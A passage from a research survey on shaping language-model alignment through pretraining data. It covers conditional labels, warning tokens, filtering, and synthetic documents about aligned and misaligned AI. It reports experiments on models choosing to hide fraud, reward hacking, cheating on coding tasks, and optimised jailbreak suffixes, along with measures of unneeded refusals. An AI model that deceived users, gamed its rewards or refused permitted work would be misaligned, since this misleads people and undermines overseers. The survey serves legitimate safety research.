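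The targets are surface properties of the text. A program can detect an email address or a badly spaced line without knowing why someone wrote it, and even toxicity is often visible in a single sentence. The models were also too small to pursue goals in any interesting sense. Korbak and colleagues called the three tasks "toy tasks". When a reader asked about models with billions of parameters, they said they were unsure whether the results would change, but they took the steady improvement with more data as weak evidence that larger models would improve too.

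In the thesis, Korbak gives an argument for conditional training that doesn't depend on these tasks. A developer can never be certain that a reward function describes what people want, and a model that maximises it may exploit its mistakes. Conditional training only changes the proportions of text that people wrote, which limits how much a mistake in the reward function can change the model. When 5% of sentences earn the good token, the earlier bound from Bayes' rule means that no sentence can become more than 20 times as common as it was.

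This protection is much weaker against deception, because people also write convincing lies. If a polite lie passes the scorers as often as the honest answer does, neither the good token nor a filter makes the lie rarer relative to that answer.

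## Later tests of tags and filters in language models

Korbak and colleagues tested labels on models with 124 million parameters. Developers have since used labels in far larger commercial models, but most published measurements come from academic models with one to a few billion parameters.

### Labels in commercial models

*Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) reports that Google added control tokens marking toxicity to a small fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a language model it released in 2023. Google identified the toxic text with Perspective API, an online classifier. *Dolma* (2024), the documentation for an open text collection, criticises Google's account for omitting the toxicity threshold and the unit of text scored, and for describing the control tokens too briefly. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the experiment or compare it properly with Korbak and colleagues'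 results.

In the *Rabbit Hole* tests, researchers repeatedly asked the finished PaLM 2 to make its last answer more toxic. It wrote seriously offensive passages about religious, ethnic and national groups, and its own safety ratings did not mark them as highly unsafe. The tests covered the whole product and did not compare it with a version without control tokens, so they don't show whether the tokens helped.

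Google has continued to combine labels with filtering. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists data filtering and "conditional pre-training" among its safety methods, with filtering applied for the strictest policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the same two methods but does not describe the labels in detail or report a measured effect.

A label can also record where a text came from, as CTRL's codes did. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested a model that had seen such source labels during pretraining. Putting Wikipedia's web address before the text to be generated lowered the model's average toxicity score. It also lowered the score of a model pretrained without the labels, but by less. Source labels don't require a toxicity classifier, but they can only steer a model toward a website's typical style, and a website's reputation is little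 evidence of whether a particular passage is honest.

### A warning token inside unsafe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested labels on models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as in Korbak and colleagues' models. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher score so that they would miss less unsafe text, though this meant more false alarms. They then inserted copies of a warning token at random positions in the unsafe text, adding 5% to its length. Safe text never contained the token, so this is one-sided labelling.

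Korbak and colleagues placed a label before each sentence, where it could guide everything that followed. A token at a random position works differently, because the model often reads some unsafe text before it sees a warning. It therefore learns to predict when a warning is likely. If each position in unsafe text has a 5% chance of holding the token, and safe text never has one, then a well-trained model should estimate

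p(warning next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(unsafe | text so far)

A predicted warning probability of 3% would correspond to an estimated 60% probability that the text is unsafe. The model has in effect learned to classify text as safe or unsafe while learning to generate it.

The absence of warnings is also informative. A stretch of 60 unsafe tokens would contain no warning only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). If 20% of documents were unsafe and the model used no other evidence, 60 tokens without a warning would lower its estimated probability that the document is unsafe from 20% to about 1%. Ordinary, untagged input therefore prompts the model to produce safe text. But nobody inserts warnings at deployment, so their absence could also mislead the model into treating a harmful conversation as safe.

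Maini and colleagues use the warning probability in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, or beams, and extends the most probable ones. The safe version adds a check at each step:

1. Extend every beam with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, calculate the probability that the next token would be the warning.
3. Discard the half of the answers with the highest warning probabilities.
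4. Keep the most probable of the remaining answers, up to the number of beams.

Suppose the support assistant keeps two beams and has four possible continuations. In two of them it recommends the unneeded add-on, and these have warning probabilities of 3% and 2%. In the other two it tells the customer that her edition already includes remote timekeeping (0.1%) or offers to check her settings (0.2%). The search discards both sales pitches, even if they were the most probable continuations.

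This check only ranks candidates against each other, so it always keeps half and discards half, even when all of them are harmless or all are harmful. It also looks only one token ahead, so a misleading answer that starts like an honest one can survive until it becomes recognisable, and by then every surviving beam may lead to the same lie. The search takes more computation than ordinary generation because the model has to evaluate each extended answer before choosing among them.

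### What the warning token contributed

In the main result of *Safety Pretraining*, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with (the attack success rate) fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The warning token was only one of several changes that together produced this fall. Maini and colleagues also rewrote moderately unsafe documents to explain the dangers, turned the worst documents into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and used those conversations to produce educational texts about ethics.

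They added most of these changes one at a time. They then trained the models to answer requests (instruction tuning), using data that included examples of refusing harmful ones. Before the test, they also fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals.

| Pretraining data or method | Attack success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
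| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| The above with refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| The above with moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Full package with warning tokens and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% | −11.6 |

The rewritten and synthetic data lowered the rate by 18.8 points from the unfiltered model, and the last step lowered it by another 11.6. That step combines the warning token with a new search method for generating answers. The search depends on the token, but the token could also affect the model on its own, and these figures don't separate the two effects. Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain, although it had the smallest effect of the three data changes. It did produce the lowest rate among the models without warning tokens.

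Filtering alone made the models slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests, probably because of the missing-example problem from the theoretical comparison. Removing every document about weapons or fraud doesn't teach a model to refuse questions about them, because ordinary web text rarely contains a question followed by a refusal. In those situations, p(s,good) is close to zero before filtering and stays there afterwards. Rewriting and synthetic refusals supply the missing aligned demonstrations.

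This makes the experiment an unfair test of filtering for cases where both good and bad replies exist. The support company already has honest replies to the customer's question, so if it deletes the misleading ones, the assistant still has examples to follow. If the company had no honest replies on some subject, writing a few might help more than deleting or labelling the misleading ones.

The filter also caused little general loss of ability. Across nine standard tests, the model trained on unfiltered text averaged 42.8% and the filtered model 42.7%. Adding rewritten text raised the average to 43.5%, and adding refusals and moral education brought it to 42.9%. These figures do not cover the model with warning tokens. Scores on school mathematics varied more, from 7.0% without filtering to 5.7% with it and 4.7% with all the synthetic data, but every model did poorly on this test.

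### Adding the token during fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues compared adding warning tokens during pretraining with adding them only during instruction tuning, which would let developers leave the pretraining data unchanged. After instruction tuning, all their models complied with almost no harmful requests. But after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics data, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model with tokens in pretraining and about 30% for the model that saw them only in instruction tuning.

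Maini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot remove unsafe behaviour learned in pretraining. However, the gap of 22 points probably overstates the effect of when the token was added. The 8% figure matches the result for the full package, while the other model had standard pretraining. Without the token, the package's rewritten text, refusals and moral education had already lowered the rate to 20.0%. Compared with the corresponding models without tokens, adding the token in pretraining lowered the rate by about 12 points, and adding it later lowered it by about 9. The token in pretraining still removed a much larger proportion of the remaining failures, but a fair comparison would add the token at different times to models with the same pretraining data. The model with tokens in pretraining was also trained on some tagged examples during instruction tuning, so it had more training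 with them.

A warning token added in fine-tuning can instead signal that the model's answer is harmful. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained three existing models to produce a "red flag" token within a harmful answer. Their training loss has three parts. The first rewards the model for predicting the token at positions up to a randomly chosen point in the answer. The second keeps the text after the token close to what the original model would have written, and the third keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

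No part of this loss makes the harmful answer more likely, whereas ordinary conditional training does so under the bad label. Red-flag training only teaches the model to recognise harmful answers, and it does not remove any harmful ability the model already had. The company running the model then blocks an answer if the token's probability exceeds a threshold, which was 0.1% for two of the models and 1% for the other. This protection depends on the company checking the probabilities before the user sees the answer. Someone running the model on their own computer could ignore the warning, and Xhonneux and colleagues exclude that case from the method's intended use.

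They also stored the training in a small add-on, so that a company could reapply it after a customer had fine-tuned the model. This could help restore the alarm without retraining the model. The comparison by Maini and colleagues did not test this use of tags added after pretraining.

### The cost in unnecessary refusals

A model that has learned to avoid unsafe text may also refuse harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 harmless requests chosen to look harmful. They used a language model to classify each answer as helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a complete refusal. They found that safety pretraining did not increase refusals, although they mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction.

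*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, found a small drawback to combining the token with Safe Beam Search. Given ordinary harmless requests, models that used the search and had seen the safety data early in training refused modestly more often than models that had seen it later, but a larger share of their non-refusals were helpful. The researchers counted answers that stopped at the warning token separately, and suggested that a developer could replace these with a standard safe reply.

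Without Safe Beam Search, early safety data slightly reduced unnecessary refusals. The extra refusals therefore seem to come from acting on the warning. A developer could limit them by making the search less strict, but this would presumably also allow more harmful answers. How strict the search should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

### When safety data should enter pretraining

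Sam and colleagues mainly studied when developers should introduce these kinds of data. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models received the rewritten text, refusals and other safety data either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training, with only safe text before that point. A fourth model trained on only safe text throughout, which makes it a filtering baseline.

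The best time depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | Start at 20% or 60% | Start at 0% |
| After instruction tuning | Start at 20% or 60% | Start at 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning | Start at about 20% | Start at 0% |
| Against optimised attacks | No clear difference | Start at 20% or 60% |

Before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' filtering result, but the two studies share researchers, data and training methods, so they are not independent. For the optimised attacks, a program searched for a string of characters that, when added to a request, made each model more likely to comply.

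An early start probably helps Safe Beam Search because the model has longer to learn which text should carry a warning. Sam and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers separated safe from unsafe text most easily in models trained with warning tokens from the beginning. It is less clear why a delay helped under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more from safety data once it has learned language and general facts, but they didn't test this.

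Sam and colleagues' results are compatible with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when used from the start. In the 2023 experiment, models with late labels first learned from an unlabelled mixture of good and bad text, and then had to unlearn part of it. Sam and colleagues' models learned only from safe text before the safety data was added, so they had less to unlearn. The newer result therefore doesn't justify adding labels late to a model already trained on unfiltered text.

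The start time also changed how much safety data each model saw, since a model that started at 60% could see it only in the last 240 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing also matters. A better test would give every model the same amount of safety data at different times. The reported variation also seems to come from generating several answers with each model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

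### What filtering removes

Filters can remove a lot of data before they remove all the harmful text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), an early study of toxicity filtering, tested three toxicity scores as cutoffs for removing web documents. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. Strict filters can also remove harmless text about marginalised groups, because toxicity classifiers often give higher scores to text that names groups people insult.

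The damage from filtering may not show in an average score. Across seven tests, Sam and colleagues found that the model with safety data from the start averaged 37.2%, compared with 36.1% for the model trained on safe text alone. Nearly all of this difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the models scored 12.7% and 6.0%. On the other six tests, they averaged 41.3% and 41.1%. The rewritten documents may have preserved facts that the filter removed, though the extra synthetic text could also have helped in other ways. Maini and colleagues found a much smaller difference on TriviaQA, 35.2% with unfiltered text and 34.6% with filtered text, so it is uncertain how much factual knowledge a model loses to such a filter.

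Pretraining on some toxic text might also help a developer control toxicity later. Li, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg tested this in the 2025 paper When Bad Data Leads to Good Models by pretraining models with about a billion parameters on different proportions of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first. But they represented toxicity more distinctly in their activations, so the researchers could suppress it with less damage to the models' other abilities.

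This result supports keeping some bad examples if the developer intends to correct the model afterwards. The base model still becomes more toxic, so the benefit depends on the correction working and lasting. It also depends on the model recognising toxicity as a distinct property, and lies may be harder to recognise because they often lack the distinctive words that insults usually contain.

### Poor text and misaligned text

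In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make a broader case against filtering. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and compared it with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half the tokens and the strictest 2.1%. They then varied the size of the models and how many times each went through its data.

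With little computing power, filtered text gave better results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. The results are average losses on three other text collections, where lower loss means better prediction. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better with unfiltered text than with four of the five filtered versions.

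Mohri and colleagues found that large models could tolerate even deliberately ruined text. They added web documents with the words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original sample. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. The shuffled documents still showed which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Random strings of letters contained almost nothing to learn, but they also did less harm to larger models.

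The computing power needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text rises quickly with the amount of data. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text from one of the standard filters after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten passes through 10 billion. Extrapolating from results like these, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations to win on a collection of 240 trillion tokens, around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Filtering for quality therefore remains useful for now, even if the projection is right.

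Their result does not carry over to misaligned demonstrations. Junk text usually looks unlike ordinary text. After a normal sentence, the chance that the document is junk is close to zero, so a large enough model can learn the junk without it affecting how the model continues good text. In the support example, however, honest and misleading agents answer the same question, and the probability of reaching a misleading agent is 0.2 however large the model is. More computing power only helps the model reproduce the 22% pitch rate more accurately.

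Mohri and colleagues' own theory depends on this difference. They consider a simple linear model that learns several tasks whose inputs are completely distinct. If the model has enough capacity, measured by its rank r, it can represent every task without interference. With too little capacity, its lowest possible error increases by

σ_{r+1}² + σ_{r+2}² + … + σ_ρ²

where each σ measures the strength of one pattern in the combined tasks, from strongest to weakest, and ρ is the number of patterns. The extra error disappears once r reaches ρ. But the proof assumes that the inputs reveal which task the model is doing. Two agents who give conflicting answers to the same question break that assumption.

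The shuffled documents are a small example of the problem. Training on them improved the model's predictions on average over whole documents. This advantage disappeared for the first word of a document, because the model had no earlier text from which to tell whether the document was shuffled. A label would have supplied that information. Filtering out the shuffled documents would also have removed the conflict, but the model would not have learned anything else from them.

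Mohri and colleagues accept that wrong information can do lasting harm. A model that repeatedly reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France would probably learn the wrong capital. But they argue that such errors are rare enough on the web for the correct information to dominate. In a small check, they used a language model to classify documents related to exam questions, and in all four subjects at least ten times as many documents supported the right answer as contradicted it. This is some reassurance about facts on which most writers agree, but much weaker reassurance about deception in a company's transcripts, where the bad demonstrations may be common or concentrated in one subject.

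### Failed attempts in fine-tuning

The same choice arises when developers fine-tune language models as agents, which use tools such as search engines to complete tasks. Developers usually keep only the successful attempts. In their 2024 paper Learning from Failure, Wang, Li and colleagues also kept failed attempts and added text to the prompt telling the model whether to produce a successful or an unsuccessful one. At deployment, they asked for a successful attempt.

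This improved results on mathematics and on questions that required several steps of reasoning. A failed attempt may contain a useful search or several correct calculations before the mistake, and successful examples are expensive to collect. In the robot experiments, conditioning was also most likely to help under these conditions. But the failures came from limited ability, so the result doesn't show whether a developer should keep examples of an agent that can do the task but chooses to deceive the user.

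| Study | Scale | Label | Filtering baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | Warning token in unsafe text | Only text with a safety score of 0 | Attack success was 43.8% with filtering and 8.4% with the full package |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | Warning token, in some models | Safe text throughout | The best start time depended on how the model generated answers |
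| Xhonneux and colleagues | Fine-tuning of three existing models | Red flag token in harmful answers | None | The token can serve as an alarm without training the model to imitate the harmful answers |
| Li and colleagues | About 1 billion parameters | None | Clean text without added toxic text | Toxic text raised initial toxicity but made it easier to suppress |
| Mohri and colleagues | Up to 7 billion parameters | None | Five standard quality filters | Unfiltered text eventually won for models with at least 330 million parameters |
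| Wang, Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning only | Request for success or failure in the prompt | Successful attempts only | Adding labelled failures improved task performance |

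## Whether aligned behaviour carries over to new situations

A deployed support assistant will get some questions for which the transcripts contain both honest and misleading replies, some for which they contain only misleading replies, and some that are unlike anything in the transcripts.

If the training data contains honest replies to a question, filtering and conditional training both train the network to answer it honestly, given the same labels and enough data. For all other questions, the assistant's reply depends on how the network generalises from other chats.

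### Several meanings fit the same labels

Suppose every labelled transcript comes from a premium customer who doesn't need the add-on. Honest agents tell these customers the truth and almost never recommend it. The label "good" could then mean "tell the truth" or "do not recommend add-ons", since both rules fit the labels equally well.

The two rules give different results in new situations. Suppose that only misleading agents handled chats about a new payroll product, and they all falsely claimed that it files tax forms automatically. The rule against add-ons permits this lie. The rule of telling the truth forbids it, but an assistant has to know the truth to follow that rule, and every transcript about the product repeats the falsehood. The bad label hints to a conditional model that something in these chats is wrong, but doesn't identify what. A filtered model has no training data about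 the product, so it might admit that it doesn't know or invent an answer.

The company might also let the assistant issue refunds, which no agent in the transcripts could do. An assistant that had learned only to avoid recommending add-ons could then hide from a customer that the company owes them a refund. More varied demonstrations would help, although the company can't anticipate every wrong rule the assistant might learn. For example, if some honest agents recommend an upgrade to standard customers who need one, the rule "do not recommend add-ons" no longer fits the labels.

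Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied this kind of ambiguity in an experiment where a language model acts as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, a set of fairness rules with no mention of cost. The researchers first trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of invented documents about clerks who followed one of these two motives. Training on documents chosen for a purpose, near or after the end of pretraining, is called midtraining. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

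In later tests, the crew that complied with the charter was not the cheapest one. The model first trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while the model first trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both had trained on the same ambiguous assignments, so the earlier documents determined how they generalised.

A small number of contrary examples largely undid this. When 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) favoured the opposite motive, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model's answers still favoured rules over profit about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its preferences would not have noticed the change.

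In the earlier example of labelling errors, 2.3% of the examples labelled good were misleading, which raised the pitch rate in familiar chats only from 5% to 6.9%. The result from Baines and colleagues suggests that the same share of errors could matter much more in new situations. The comparison is loose because their other examples gave no evidence for either motive, while honest transcripts contain many truthful statements unrelated to add-ons. Baines and colleagues also ran most of their conditions only once.

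### Mistakes that lead away from the demonstrations

A model can reach an unfamiliar situation through its own mistakes, even on a familiar task. A robot that learns to pick up a cup by copying a skilled operator may drift slightly to one side, see the cup from an angle the operator never saw, and drift further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the standard bound on this problem. Consider a task of T steps in which each wrong action costs 1. In situations that the demonstrators reached, the cloned model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, so a first mistake at step t costs all T − t + 1 remaining steps. The expected cost is then at most

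ε [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε T(T + 1)/2

which people usually round up to εT². With ε = 0.01, a chat of 10 replies contains up to 0.55 bad replies on average, and a chat of 20 replies contains up to 2.1. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the cost. If the model always recovered at the next step, the figures would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

Bad demonstrations often show the situations that follow a mistake. In the original set of 10,000 transcripts, honest agents pitch the unneeded add-on in 5% of their replies and misleading agents in 90%. If these rates hold throughout a chat, the numbers of transcripts that begin with a run of pitches are as follows.

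| Pitches so far | Honest transcripts | Misleading transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,620 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,458 |

An assistant trained only on honest transcripts sees just one example of what to do after the agent has made its pitch three times. The misleading transcripts add 1,458 chats that reach this point, but in 90% of them the agent makes the pitch a fourth time, so they teach the assistant what such a chat looks like but rarely show it how to stop.

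The other 146 are more useful, as long as the agent's next reply is honest. A model can learn recovery from these replies through either conditioning or loss masking, but only if the company labels each reply separately. The robot demonstrations in ALIGN were useful in the same way, because the operators failed on purpose and then completed the task.

### Labels that carry over to new facts

A label can help in a chat with no good examples only if the network learns something general about what the label means. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with meaningless tags. They gave famous people made-up aliases and wrote short "definitions" of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate training examples contained questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always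 fitted the person named in the definition when it had one tag, and never when it had the other.

The researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on this material, then trained it on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags. This second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it showed which definitions were correct. The model still answered later questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so this difference must have come from the first stage. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and larger in larger models.

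A further test used tags that were only partly reliable. When a tag was right half the time, the model ignored it. When it was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. An imperfect label can therefore still be useful, but the model may absorb a false example more readily if it is given the good label.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to rely on the reliable tag in general. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third, new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages of training. They also warn that all their datasets were artificial.

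If real labels work like this, a conditional support assistant might give less weight to the false payroll claims because they came with the bad label. But a warning in plain English can have little effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on false documents that opened with a warning that the documents had been inserted to make models believe something false. The models recognised the warning when asked about it, but the training still made them more likely to believe the claims. Clear signs of falsehood weakened the belief only when the claim was egregious.

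A likely reason for the difference is that the training data for Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model contained evidence about each tag. During the first stage, using the reliable definitions made the answers easier to predict, and using the unreliable ones made them harder to predict. The training data contained no such evidence about the warnings. A developer who adds labels may therefore need many examples in which the label helps the network predict something.

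### Moral reflections from the start of pretraining

The tags affected which facts a model learned, but a developer also needs to know whether training text can affect behaviour in new situations. Synthetic Persona Pretraining, the method of Minder and colleagues, adds a written judgement to the text instead of a label. A language model read part of a web document and wrote a first-person reflection on it, guided by a constitution, a list of values for the finished assistant to follow. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about 10% of the documents, which included all those that the classifier had flagged as harmful and an equal amount of benign text.

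A special assistant token preceded each reflection and, later, the finished assistant's replies in conversation. Like the codes in CTRL, the token was a source label. It marked who was speaking, but not whether the surrounding document was good or bad.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues compared five versions:

- an ordinary model;
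- a filtered model, for which the harmful documents did not count towards the training loss;
- a model with reflections throughout pretraining;
- a model with reflections only in the last tenth of pretraining;
- a model with reflections at both times.

None of the five used plain good/bad tags, and neither did the seven variations that the researchers tried at a smaller scale, which changed the content, position or coverage of the reflections or removed the loss on harmful documents. The researchers did test one outside model trained with tags, which Maini and colleagues built using warning tokens. But that model also differed in its other data and had trained on ten times as many tokens as the small models, so it can't show how a tag compares with a reflection.

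Minder and colleagues tested the models on moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the later training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The models with reflections from the start chose the risky, misaligned option less often than the ordinary model. The filtered model and the model with only late reflections did not improve on the ordinary model. Across the dilemmas, the models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

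The early and late models learned from the same documents and reflections, so the difference between them came from timing. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the early model did about 4 percentage points better on the dilemmas than the late one. In the larger experiment, the gap was about 19 points. On the harder half of a test about the constitution, the gap grew from about 7 to 14 points. The two experiments differed in both model size and amount of text, so they don't show which of these mattered, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

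The result also depended on the later training. All five versions normally learned to hold conversations from 300,000 examples, whose answers came from the same generator and constitution as the reflections. When Minder and colleagues replaced these answers with ordinary ones but kept the questions, the early model largely lost its advantage on the dilemmas. The values seem to have carried over to the assistant only when its conversation training resembled the reflections.

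In a further test, every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution was removed. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, on average over five articles, while the ordinary model never cited it. This suggests that the model with early reflections carried something from pretraining into its replies as an assistant, although citing an article doesn't show that the model follows it.

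The model with late reflections resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests) at least as well as the one with only early reflections. The same change in training can therefore affect an assistant's refusals and its choices in unfamiliar dilemmas differently.

The dilemmas are a limited test. Each offers two options, and Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities the models assigned to them instead of letting the models write an answer. The 3-billion-parameter models often hedged or refused when they answered freely. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than noticing, during a task, that a moral choice has come up.

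### Removing text about AI or adding good examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that filtering considerably reduced misaligned choices. They studied whether a language model acts the way its training text says AI systems act, in which case stories and articles about dangerous AI would make the model more dangerous. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of other material.

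One model was pretrained on unfiltered text. Another was pretrained after a keyword filter had removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more were pretrained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved well in the synthetic documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

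Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated synthetic documents about similar situations, nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
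|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding aligned examples helped much more, even on the textbook questions. Doing both worked about as well as only adding examples. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have had little preference either way.

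The added documents gave the model aligned examples to follow, as Maini and colleagues' synthetic refusals did. Both experiments compared filtering with adding new aligned demonstrations, so neither shows how filtering compares with labelling the existing text.

The differences persisted after Tice and colleagues trained all the models as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model with aligned documents. Average scores across seven ability tests fell by a modest 2 to 4 points.

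Late training also worked here, unlike on Minder and colleagues' dilemmas. A model trained on aligned documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after assistant training, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. This may be because these documents described situations much like those in the test questions. The reflections were mostly about unrelated web pages, so the model had to generalise further from them, which may make early training more important.

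### Tests further from the training documents

In March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same synthetic documents on a stronger model, similar to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. It then used reinforcement learning to teach all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. It gave them no safety training, because that could have hidden the effect of the documents.

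On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three versions scored in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and they were smaller still on the textbook questions. The effect mostly disappeared on tests that were less like the documents. On five of seven conversation tests, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same, and each did better on one of the other two. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

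On every conversation test, models trained with either kind of document did as well as or better than models trained without them. OpenAI hypothesises that reading about misalignment, whichever way the AI in the story behaves, may make the subject more prominent to the model and so help it learn good behaviour later. The researchers tested only one type of document, added only after pretraining, and say other types might generalise better.

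The clerk experiment led to a similar conclusion. In one version of the experiment, Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning. The other two appeared only in the earlier documents. Those documents raised compliance with the two undemonstrated clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

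Many of the documents showed clerks applying the two clauses. When the researchers replaced these documents with descriptions that contained no worked examples, compliance improved less. In a separate test with an invented programming language, models followed rules that had not been demonstrated less often as fine-tuning continued. These results favour adding demonstrations for any situation a developer can foresee. A label alone contains even less information than a description, but it is attached to many demonstrations, which might make its meaning easier to learn.

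### The case for labelling text about AI

Before these experiments, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that developers should find out whether predictions of misaligned AI were making models misaligned. One remedy he wanted them to test was conditional pretraining, in which a developer labels text that portrays AI as deceptive or hostile and then runs the assistant under a different label. The model could then learn from all the discussion of AI risk without treating the hostile AI as a description of itself.

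This would avoid a serious objection to filtering, that a model may need to know about misconduct to recognise it. Suppose the company rewards its assistant for short chats, and the assistant discovers that it can close tickets without solving the problem. A model that has read about reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task, has some basis for recognising this as cheating. A filtered model could discover the same trick without having read why people object to it. Filtering would also make a model less useful for research on AI safety.

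Tice and colleagues partly accept this objection. Their filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations, and they think it was probably unaware of many relevant considerations. Yet it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. This is limited evidence against the objection, because the test described both actions, so the model didn't have to recognise misconduct without help. Tice and colleagues also suggest developers might still filter especially dangerous details, such as how people monitor a model's reasoning.

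Turner responded to a related worry, that a capable model would eventually work out what the filter had removed. He distinguished knowing that deception exists from expecting AI systems to deceive. A filtered model might learn about deception later without becoming inclined to practise it, and he proposed measuring whether this happens. Filtering could therefore keep working after the model learns the facts, but this doesn't help a model that needs those facts before it has learned them. Aligned examples can supply the missing facts. In many of Tice and colleagues' documents, the AI considers a misaligned action and rejects it, so the model reads about the misconduct along with the reasons against it.

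*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any of this matters much, because it holds that pretraining influences a model's alignment less than the later stages do. It notes that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant it had been trained to be and not like an AI from science fiction. OpenAI's results support this view. Minder and colleagues' results support it only in part, because their early reflections made a large difference on the dilemmas, but only with suitable conversation training.

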